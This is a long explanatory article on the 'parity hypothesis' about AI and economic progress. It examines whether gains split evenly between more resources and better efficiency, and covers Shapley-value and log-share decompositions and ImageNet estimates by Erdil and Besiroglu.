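# The parity hypothesis: is progress in AI, computing and economies split evenly between more resources and better efficiency?

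## What does the parity hypothesis claim?

The parity hypothesis is the claim that progress in a field usually comes about equally from using more resources and from using them more efficiently. Ege Erdil proposed it on 21 August 2023 in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in artificial intelligence, wrote that he kept noticing the same split in largely unrelated fields.

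He gave three examples. In image recognition, he credited better algorithms with somewhat less than half of the progress between 2012 and 2022, and more computing power and data with the rest. In computer chess, the programs of 2015 were stronger than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he attributed roughly half of that gain to faster hardware and half to better programs. For fast-growing economies, chiefly China and India, he cited research that attributes growth in output per worker about equally to extra capital per worker and to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain.

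The computing half of this idea predates Erdil's version. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) surveyed six areas of algorithms research and found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. If those figures are growth rates, algorithms account for a third to a half of the total. The economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, asked in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013) how two such different processes could improve at similar rates. Huge companies make hardware, with close coordination and internal research, while algorithms come mostly from small groups who watch and copy each other. Erdil extended the idea from computing to economies by considering resources in general instead of only hardware.

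### More resources, or better use of them

A car can go farther because it has more petrol or because its engine gets more kilometres out of each litre. Adding petrol is resource growth, an increase in an input. Improving the engine is an efficiency gain, which can be described equally well as the same distance on less petrol or more distance on the same petrol. Distance is litres multiplied by kilometres per litre, so the two kinds of improvement multiply. Doubling both takes the car four times as far.

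In AI, the resource is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to the online essay *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*.

In AI, better efficiency means software progress, which Anson Ho defines in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Many people, including Ho in the past, have called this "algorithmic progress", but he now thinks the phrase is probably a misnomer because much of the gain may come from the data. A larger dataset counts as more resources, while a cleaner or better-chosen dataset of the same size counts as better efficiency.

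Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year. A model trained with twice as many operations, using methods that need half as many for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, uses the same idea, defining effective FLOP as the operations that a given performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, used an earlier version in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They asked the reader to imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018.

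All of these definitions hold performance fixed, but it is not obvious what that means. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that it seems to depend on which test one uses. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives the example of a lab that improves its training data by adding artificially generated text, most of it computer code. The compute that a model needs to score 50 per cent will probably fall further on a programming test than on a test of general knowledge, and it may fall by a different amount for a score of 90 per cent. Some new abilities are also impossible with the old method, however much compute it uses. GPT-3, for example, handled only text and could not have learned to work with images, so by a strict reading of the definition the efficiency gain since then is infinite.

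Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Reproducing an existing capability this way takes much less compute. But as Ho observes in an essay for Epoch AI, distillation does not let a lab go beyond the best existing model with the same compute, which a gain in effective compute should allow.

The boundary between resources and efficiency can also shift. Suppose a lab learns to keep its chips busy for more of each hour. This counts as resource growth if training compute is measured in operations, but as an efficiency gain if it is measured in hours of chip time, since the same chips now do more. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* treats both measures as valid and does the calculations both ways. Any figure for the split in a field therefore depends on which test is used and what is called a resource.

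### Why the comparison uses logarithms

When gains multiply, it is hard to divide the total between them. Suppose the car first went 400 kilometres, on 40 litres of petrol at 10 kilometres per litre, and now goes 1,600, on 80 litres at 20 kilometres per litre. If the driver adds the extra petrol first, it adds 400 kilometres and the new engine then adds 800. If the driver changes the engine first, the engine adds 400 and the petrol then adds 800. Each change doubles the distance, but the number of kilometres credited to it depends on the order.

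Logarithms remove this problem by turning multiplication into addition. In logarithms to base 2, which count doublings, the petrol and the engine each contributed one doubling, whichever came first, so the split is 50/50. In general, if resources grow by a factor R and efficiency by a factor E, the log share of resources is log R divided by the sum of log R and log E. This share is the same for any base of logarithm, and the split is even when R equals E.

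Hernandez and Brown report that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute needed to reach a fixed standard of image recognition fell 25-fold. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, in a passage they describe as more speculative than the rest of the paper. The efficiency gain looks negligible when the two factors are compared directly. Measured in doublings, however, about 18.2 came from more compute and 4.6 from better efficiency, a split of 80 per cent to 20.

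That is not an even split, but they also thought the factor of 25 was probably too low, because it leaves out the advances that first made a capability possible. They suggested that these advances might be worth another factor of 100 or more. A further factor of 100 would raise the efficiency share from 20 per cent to 38 per cent. Because the shares are calculated from logarithms, a hundredfold uncertainty about one factor moves the split by less than twenty percentage points.

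They also compress differences that matter in practice. For a field that has improved 10,000-fold overall, these are the factors behind some possible splits:

| Log share, resources / efficiency | Growth in resources | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| 60 / 40 | about 250-fold | about 40-fold |
| 75 / 25 | 1,000-fold | 10-fold |
| 90 / 10 | about 4,000-fold | about 2.5-fold |

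### Three readings of an even split

Erdil's post moves between three claims of different strength, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others.

Read literally, "an even split" means shares close to 50/50. This is the version a forecaster could use, since anyone who knew how fast resources were growing would also know roughly how fast efficiency was improving. One lopsided field would not refute it, because Erdil says only that the split is "usually" even. To test it fairly, someone would have to pick a set of fields before working out their splits. It would count against the claim if the shares in that set were scattered widely instead of bunching around half, or if better measurements in Erdil's own three fields moved the shares well away from half.

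A looser claim is that the two shares are of the same order. Erdil notes that more pessimistic estimates of China's growth give a split of 75 per cent to 25, and he calls the two effects "still at least comparable". On the scale of the table, a thousandfold change from one source and a tenfold change from the other would also be split 75/25, and so would count as comparable. Only fields in which one source accounted for nearly all the progress, with splits of around 95/5, would clearly count against this claim.

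The parity hypothesis is a weak claim. If shares were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, half of all fields would land between 25/75 and 75/25, and three fields in a row would do so one time in eight. The chance of all three landing between 40/60 and 60/40 would be less than one in a hundred. So the three examples are striking only if the narrower figures hold up. Even then, they would be less striking if someone chose them because they came out even.

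The last claim is that even shares reflect similar returns to investment in resources and in efficiency. The returns to investment in a factor, written r, are the percentage by which it eventually rises when investment in it rises by one per cent. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives an example from software: if doubling all the research effort so far also doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. In the simple model that Erdil offers as an explanation, each factor's share of progress is proportional to its r, so even shares imply similar returns. Economists can estimate returns without splitting up progress, so this claim can be tested separately. It would fail if the returns to resources and to efficiency differed several-fold in a field where the shares were even. Similar returns alongside very uneven shares would instead be evidence against the model.

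Here too Erdil allows a wide margin. For computer vision he expects software returns of about 1, cites an estimate of about 2.5, and judges it "not too far off". He then settles on an even weaker claim, that the returns to efficiency tend to be of order one, meaning neither tiny nor enormous. He also makes an exception for niche problems, where he would compare only the contributions that respond to the field's own spending. A small field benefits from the worldwide improvement in computer chips without paying for it, so its investors never weighed that improvement against anything else. The exception is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away an uneven split after the fact, unless one says beforehand which fields are niche.

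None of the three claims implies that the two sources of progress are independent. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* warns against treating each source's share of progress as its causal contribution, because some of the efficiency gains might never have happened without the growth in compute. Similarly, one of Hanson's candidate explanations in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* was that faster machines let people try more ideas for algorithms. A 50/50 split in the accounts therefore does not mean that half the progress would remain if resources stopped growing.

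### The standing of the claim

Erdil presented the pattern as an observation rather than deriving it from a theorem. He did not decide in advance which fields to examine or how close to even a split had to be. The image-recognition figure comes from a paper he wrote with Tamay Besiroglu. He calls his explanation speculative, says there is no good prior reason to expect the returns he infers, and finds none of the alternative explanations completely satisfactory.

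The choice of fields may bias any test of the parity hypothesis. Hernandez and Brown report that Grace wanted readers to treat her estimates as optimistic, not representative, because fast-moving problems attract notice and problems with good measures of success may well move faster. Few people would write a study of algorithmic progress in a field where the algorithms had hardly changed. Published splits will therefore tend to lack cases where efficiency contributed almost nothing, which would be the strongest evidence against the hypothesis.

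The post had a modest reception, with 51 points and a single comment. In LessWrong's retrospective vote on the posts of 2023, it came 187th of the 214 listed in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, outside the 50 that the site chose to display. However, *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* credits Erdil with pointing out that efficiency and hardware seem to grow at similar speeds, and adds that this is "perhaps not entirely coincidental".

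The only comment was a review written for that vote. The reviewer called the pattern "a neat stylised fact, if it's true" and hoped people would check it in more domains. They liked having the examples, a theory and its predictions in one place, but saw plenty of room to criticise the model, which did not obviously deal with the costs of the investments, as opposed to their returns. They were still willing to keep parity as a rule of thumb, open to revision.

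## How can progress be divided between resources and efficiency?

Researchers have four main ways to work out the split. They can add up growth rates, track how much compute a fixed result takes, run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, or use Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. These methods need different data, and a split that looks even by one may look uneven by another.

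### Adding growth rates

A log share compares the start of a period with its end, but the same sum works at any moment in between. When performance P is the product of resources R and efficiency E, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

g(P) = g(R) + g(E)

Resources' share of progress is then g(R) divided by g(P). Erdil built his model in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* on this identity, which holds for any number of factors.

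Studies of AI often give doubling times instead of growth rates, and a factor that doubles every T months contributes 12/T doublings a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They took from earlier work a doubling time of about six months for training compute. Efficiency therefore contributes about 1.5 doublings a year and resources about 2, so resources account for about 57 per cent of the total.

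The sum is accurate only if the factors multiply. This requires that a better method save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is not always true, and that separate improvements not overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested several improvements to language models one at a time. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older baseline. Adding the logarithms of the separate gains would therefore overstate the logarithmic growth in efficiency by about half.

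### Fixing a level of performance

In AI, researchers usually measure efficiency gains by picking a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and estimating the compute used to train the first model to reach it. Each later model that reaches the same level with less compute than any before it sets a new record. If researchers plot these records against time on a logarithmic scale, the points fall roughly along a line whose slope gives the rate of efficiency gain. To divide progress between resources and efficiency, they also need a separate figure for the growth in compute.

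This method works without a theory of how performance responds to compute, but it needs enough models to draw a line through, and often there are only a handful. Ho's essay for Epoch AI mentions a line that implied a 30,000-fold gain in a single year, which he dismisses as an outlier.

The share of progress credited to efficiency also depends on the performance level chosen. Old methods might need only a little more compute than new ones to reach an easy level but vastly more to reach a hard one, and at the hard level almost all the progress looks like efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate that the compute needed for image recognition halved every eight months or so at one accuracy level and in less than a month at another. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect when they compared LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers,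 the type behind today's language models. Transformers needed about 8 times less compute at an easy level and 29 times less at a harder one.

### Swapping old and new

With ordinary software, someone who still has an old computer and an old program can do the experiment directly by running both the old and new programs on both the old and new computers.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, partly separated the effects of better hardware and better software for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three solvers dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. The problems had to be easy enough for the old solvers and the old computer to solve some of them, but hard enough to show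 a difference between the two setups, so the result depended partly on which problems were chosen.

A contest of this kind shows whether two decades of hardware progress helped more than two decades of software progress. To calculate each one's share of the total improvement, one also needs results for the old program on the old machine, as a starting point, and for the new program on the new machine. Erdil's chess figures are missing a different combination, the old program on new hardware.

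AI researchers can now do something similar with small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of model designs and public training datasets representing the years from 2019 to 2025. In their largest runs, the newest data alone cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest design alone cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold. Measured jointly, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Both factors are software, so the experiment does not directly test the parity hypothesis, but it is a second case in which multiplying separate gains greatly overstates the combined gain.

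### Averaging over every order

Even with all four combinations measured, the split can depend on the order of the changes, as it did with the car. In an invented example, an AI model gets 10 of 100 exam questions right. It gets 30 with more compute and the old methods, 15 with better methods and the old compute, and 85 with both more compute and better methods.

The total gain is 75 questions, but the split between compute and methods depends on which is counted first, even though the model is the same. If compute is counted first, it adds 20 questions and methods add the other 55, so the split is 27 per cent compute and 73 per cent methods. If methods are counted first, they add 5 and compute adds 70, so the split is 93 per cent compute and 7 per cent methods.

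The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over both orders. Compute gets the average of 20 and 70, which is 45 questions, and methods get the average of 55 and 5, which is 30, so the split is 60/40.

In general, let resources alone add a, efficiency alone add b, and the two together add a + b + c. The joint term c is whatever the combination achieves beyond the sum of the separate effects, in this case 50 questions. Resources add a if they come first and a + c if they come second, and the same goes for efficiency with b, so the averages are:

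- credit to resources = a + c/2
- credit to efficiency = b + c/2

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) argues for dividing credit this way because no other rule has all of the following properties. The credits add up exactly to the total, they don't depend on the order in which the factors are considered, and a factor that never makes any difference gets no credit. If the outcome is rescaled, the credits rescale in proportion, and they also add up across outcomes.

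The number of orders to average grows with the number of factors. Erdil and Besiroglu used three factors (compute, data and algorithms), which makes six orders. They also had to estimate results for combinations that nobody had tried, such as the methods of 2012 with the compute of 2022. They used predictions from a statistical model fitted to published results, so any error in the model carries over into the shares. Ho and colleagues, who used a similar method, warn that bigger models and better algorithms tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

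### The pull towards half

Giving each factor half of the joint term is a convention, and it matters a great deal when the joint term is large. In the exam example, compute alone was worth four times as much as better methods alone, yet the final split was 60/40, because two-thirds of the gain came from the combination. The formulas above can be rearranged to give the share of resources as:

1/2 + (a − b) / 2(a + b + c)

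As c grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the share approaches half, whatever a and b are. If neither factor has any effect without the other, the split is exactly 50/50. In one worked example from Audoly and colleagues, a variable that has no effect unless another is present still receives half of the two variables' joint effect.

Large joint terms are not exotic. They arise whenever two factors multiply and someone measures the result in plain units, such as the kilometres a car can travel. For a 10,000-fold improvement, the two methods compare as follows:

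| Growth in resources | Efficiency gain | Log shares | Shapley shares of plain output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| about 250-fold | about 40-fold | 60 / 40 | 51 / 49 |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 75 / 25 | 55 / 45 |
| about 4,000-fold | about 2.5-fold | 90 / 10 | 70 / 30 |

When progress is divided using Shapley values, a field whose resources grew a thousandfold and whose efficiency grew only tenfold looks close to parity. A finding of parity can therefore result partly from the method.

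The joint term can also move the shares away from half. If either factor alone would get most of the exam questions right, the other can add little, so c is negative. In the figures from Patel and Han, on a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66 per cent of the sum of the two separate gains, but 72 per cent of the joint gain once the negative joint term has been shared out. Shapley values don't always produce parity. Ho and colleagues used them to credit between 60 and 95 per cent of progress in language models to scaling and the rest to algorithms.

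The split also depends on how many factors are counted. If compute, data and algorithms are all useless without one another, each gets a third of the credit, so resources get two-thirds and efficiency gets one-third. Audoly and colleagues describe an extension that treats a group of factors as one, and grouping compute and data would move the split back towards half and half. If a study published a, b and c separately, readers could see how much of its result came from dividing the joint term.

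### The scale of performance

Since a, b and c are differences in performance, they also depend on the units used to measure it. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold and the second cuts them by less than half. One remedy is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale the first gain is more than nine times as large as the second.

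The choice of scale can change the split. Suppose more compute alone would raise accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, better methods alone would raise it to 80, and both together would raise it to 99. If compute comes first, it gets 82 per cent of the credit when the scale is accuracy, but only 48 per cent when it is log-odds. Compute's Shapley share, which averages over both orders, hardly changes, at 60 per cent on accuracy and 59 on log-odds. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis in log-odds, the shares moved by less than three percentage points. So averaging over orders makes the split less sensitive to the choice of scale, at least between these two.

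Chess Elo ratings are already on a logarithmic scale, much like log-odds, because a 400-point lead means that the stronger side should score about ten times as many points as the weaker. Another option is to convert each improvement into the extra compute that would have had the same effect, then take the logarithm. If resources and efficiency multiply, the joint term on this scale is zero and the Shapley shares equal the log shares.

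Most AI tests also stop being useful within a few years, because models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) statistically combines many tests into a single scale of capability, which allows comparisons over longer periods. However, a split between resources and efficiency calculated directly from these scores would still depend on how the scale is spaced.

### The start and end of the period

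The same method applied to the same data can give very different answers for different pairs of models. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 25 to 71 per cent of the improvement, depending on the pair. In language modelling, Ho and colleagues estimated that larger models and more data accounted for 59 per cent of the progress between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, and 95 per cent between a 2018 transformer and OpenAI's GPT-2, released a year later. Someone looking for an even split could therefore probably find a pair of models that gave one.

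An unusual starting point can distort a threshold estimate in the same way. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, which would make almost any later model look efficient by comparison.

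The measured efficiency gain also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers that all share one modern design. Their efficiency gain grows by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when compared with ordinary transformers.

### Cheaper chips and better data

All of these methods require first deciding what counts as a resource. A cheaper chip that lets a lab afford more operations adds to resources if they are measured in operations, but improves efficiency if they are measured in money. Hernandez and Brown cite a competition in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, through a combination of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI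 Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, also defines efficiency broadly. He treats the compute in scaling laws (the formulas that predict performance from compute) as "logical compute", an abstract quantity of work, so hardware, algorithms and systems can all improve how efficiently physical resources deliver it.

A rough estimate by Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, shows how much depends on this. He looked at nanochat, a recent small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests but costs about $73 to train, where GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggested that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from making fuller use of the chips, and 8-fold from better data. He isn't an expert on training language models, as he says himself, and these are guesses. But suppose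 they were right, and suppose that spending in some field had also grown 600-fold while costs fell in this way. The split would then depend on the definition:

| What counts as resources | Growth in resources | Efficiency gain | Log shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | 600-fold | 600-fold | 50 / 50 |
| Operations performed | 9,000-fold | 40-fold | 71 / 29 |
| Operations performed and better data | 72,000-fold | 5-fold | 87 / 13 |

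Every row describes the same history, but the split is exactly even when resources are measured in money and far from even when only better algorithms count as efficiency.

Mixing definitions is worse, because it can count the same gain twice. Byrnes imagines a lab that keeps its chips 60 per cent busy. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 per cent until engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers might fairly call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But if an outsider has already counted all the new chips as working at 60 per cent, multiplying by 1.5 would overstate the lab's compute.

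Data is the hardest case to divide. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether newer models needed less data because the data was better or because the algorithms made better use of it. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits data with most of the progress that compute does not explain, but he too finds its effects hard to separate from those of algorithms. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, began to work well on language models partly because of new algorithms. But it also needed models that already succeeded often enough to earn some rewards, and Millidge attributes that largely to better data.

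## Is the split even in image recognition?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms and extra compute contributed about equally to progress in image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Larger datasets contributed a smaller amount, so resources as a whole (compute and data) account for roughly 60% of the progress and better algorithms for 40%. Both figures have a wide margin of error.

The evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Entrants trained on the same images and took the same hidden test, which allowed five guesses per image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates: 28.2 per cent in 2010, 16.4 per cent in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and 2.25 per cent in 2017. A trained human gets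 about 5 per cent wrong. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, but researchers kept using the dataset. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter measure, top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess. AlexNet scored about 63 per cent on it, and the best models of 2022 scored over 90 per cent.

### An equation for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to cover 124 models with published ImageNet results. They took at most three models from any one paper, and left out re-implementations of older models and designs found by automated search. Most papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it, either by counting the operations in the network or by multiplying chip time by the chip's speed. For the second method they often had to assume that the chips ran at 30 per cent of their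 peak speed.

They then fitted this equation, in which P is top-1 accuracy:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(data)

C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data, measured as multiples of what AlexNet used (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images), so both are zero for AlexNet. The logistic function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the two fractions, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is. The full version also has a random error term.

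| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Starting level of effective compute | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | Yearly gain in using compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | Starting level of effective data | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | Yearly gain in using data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
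| β_data | Effect of more data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The data alone could not determine these coefficients precisely, so Erdil and Besiroglu gave each one a prior, a bell curve centred on zero that penalises large values. The priors have a variance of 1 for the two starting levels and 0.09 for the other four coefficients. When the researchers refitted the equation to random resamples of the dataset without the priors, about 5 per cent of the refits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

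The rate of software progress follows from two of the coefficients. Doubling the compute raises C by 0.154 × log 2, or about 0.107, and a year of better algorithms raises it by 0.159. Better algorithms therefore take 0.107/0.159 of a year, about eight months, to raise C as much as doubling the compute does. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, the average over their refits, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 months. Their average is probably longer than eight months because a few of the refits implied very slow progress.

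In an invented example, AlexNet has a σ(C) of 71 per cent and a σ(D) of 86 per cent, and their product, 61 per cent, is close to its real score. A hypothetical model from 2022 has 30,000 times the compute and 1,000 times the data. Ten years of better algorithms alone would have raised accuracy from 61 to 81 per cent. The extra resources alone would have raised it to 83 per cent, and both together raise it to 90 per cent. Algorithms therefore account for 69 per cent of the gain if they are added first and 24 per cent if they are added last. Their Shapley share, the average of the two, is just under half.

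The joint term here is negative, so it doesn't pull the split towards half. The separate gains, of 20 and 23 points, add up to more than the joint gain of 30 because accuracy has less room to rise as it approaches 100 per cent. The joint term is also negative on the log-odds scale. If this equation is roughly right, then the near-even result for image recognition is not just a product of the averaging.

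### Which shares count as even?

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the equation to pairs of well-known models. AlexNet dates from 2012, ResNet-50 from 2015, ResNeXt-101 from 2016, BiT-L from 2019, ViT-H/14 from 2020 and ViT-e from 2022. These are some of the Shapley shares, in per cent:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 35.1 | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6 | 29.3 | none |
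| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8 | 47.2 | 12.1 |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 11.9 |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6 | 43.6 | 14.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30.1 | 45.3 | 24.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3 | 41.6 | 28.1 |

In the four remaining pairs, which also start from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101, algorithms get between 24.9 and 35.2 per cent.

Between AlexNet and ViT-e, the pair of models that covers the whole decade, the split between algorithms and compute is almost exactly even, at 49 to 51. But a larger dataset is a resource too, and counting data with compute makes the split 42 to 58. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary for Epoch AI, rounded the overall result to 45 per cent compute, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data. When Erdil proposed the hypothesis in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, he counted data as a resource, which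 favours the hypothesis less, and put the split at 40 per cent algorithms and 60 per cent resources, at the edge of what could reasonably be called even.

In the invented example, treating compute and data as separate factors barely changes the share of credit that goes to algorithms, and does not lower it. The share is 47 per cent when compute and data are separate and 46 per cent when they form one group.

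The split also changed over the decade. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of the improvement between AlexNet and the ResNets, but about a third after the ResNets. The shares changed because resource use changed. The ResNets trained on the same 1.28 million images as AlexNet, while later models used far more data as well as more compute. The equation can't show whether algorithmic progress slowed down, because it holds the yearly gain from algorithms constant. The overall split is near half because it averages a period when efficiency led and a period when resources led. A study that stopped in 2016 would have put the algorithms' share well above half.

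Most of the improvement credited to algorithms comes from better use of compute. Depending on the pair, this explains between four and eleven times as much of the improvement as better use of data does. This comparison is shaky because more than half of the models used exactly the same training set. In replies to comments on the LessWrong version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the two researchers said this left them highly uncertain about anything to do with data.

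### How fast did the algorithms improve?

Hernandez and Brown measured the rate of improvement more directly two years earlier. They trained open-source versions of well-known networks from scratch and recorded how many operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which they put at 79.1 per cent with five guesses per image. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. The 25-fold gain in their estimate of effective compute comes from the same trend, measured only to 2018.

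EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, which won the contest in 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each took more than twice as many operations, so it reduced total operations only 4.3-fold. Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions, including batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, and residual connections, which let signals skip over layers. They did not measure how much each invention contributed.

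Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rate fall more smoothly during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but barely affected final accuracy.

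Why did Erdil and Besiroglu find progress nearly twice as fast? They give two reasons. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low bar, and progress looks faster at a higher one:

| Top-1 accuracy required | Halving time of compute |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The collapse in the last row occurs because σ(D) is 86 per cent with AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, so according to the equation no amount of compute would have produced a score of 88. Once methods improve enough to make that score possible, the compute they need falls from infinity, so a halving time means little near that point.

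But the low threshold explains little of the disagreement, because the choice of threshold hardly matters in the range that both studies cover. At 60 per cent, slightly below AlexNet's own score, the table still gives 7.7 months, not 16. Hernandez and Brown also tried a higher threshold, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and got 17 months.

The other reason is that an old network re-implemented with current tools benefits from years of software improvements, which makes the old methods look better than they were. Hernandez and Brown thought that their version of AlexNet had better starting values than the original. However, faster software libraries don't change the number of operations a network performs, so they could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates only where compute was inferred from chip time. Excluding designs found by automated search also removes networks like EfficientNet, which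 set Hernandez and Brown's final record. The gap between 9 and 16 months remains partly unexplained, though 16 is well inside the interval from 4 to 25.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* offers a third figure. It found that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, which is a doubling about every 11 months. (It also found that compute explained 43 per cent of the variance in ImageNet performance, but this describes the differences between models and isn't compute's share of progress.)

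These rates imply different splits. Suppose that compute grew 30,000-fold between 2012 and 2022, which is the growth that would exactly match the algorithmic gain implied by the fitted coefficients. Leaving data aside, the log shares would be:

| Estimate | Halving time | Efficiency gain in ten years | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 180-fold | 34% |
| *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* | 11 months | 2,200-fold | 43% |
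| Erdil and Besiroglu, average | 9 months | 11,000-fold | 47% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, slow end | 25 months | 26-fold | 24% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, fast end | 3.6 months | 15 billion-fold | 69% |

The three central estimates of algorithms' share of progress fall between a third and a half. The most thorough estimate has an interval from about a quarter to more than two-thirds. That supports the looser claim that the two sources of progress are comparable, but it can't establish that they are equal.

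### A small experiment with an old network

The Shapley shares depend on predictions for untried combinations of methods and resources. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one tiny experiment in which such combinations were actually built. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits, then tried it with modern methods, with more data, and with both.

His reconstruction of the original made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images. Modern methods alone cut this to 32. The old methods, trained on about seven times as many images and for many more steps, made 54 mistakes. Combining the modern methods with the extra images and training cut the number to 24. The share due to each change depends on which is made first. Averaged over both orders, methods account for 69 per cent of the reduction in mistakes and resources for 31 per cent.

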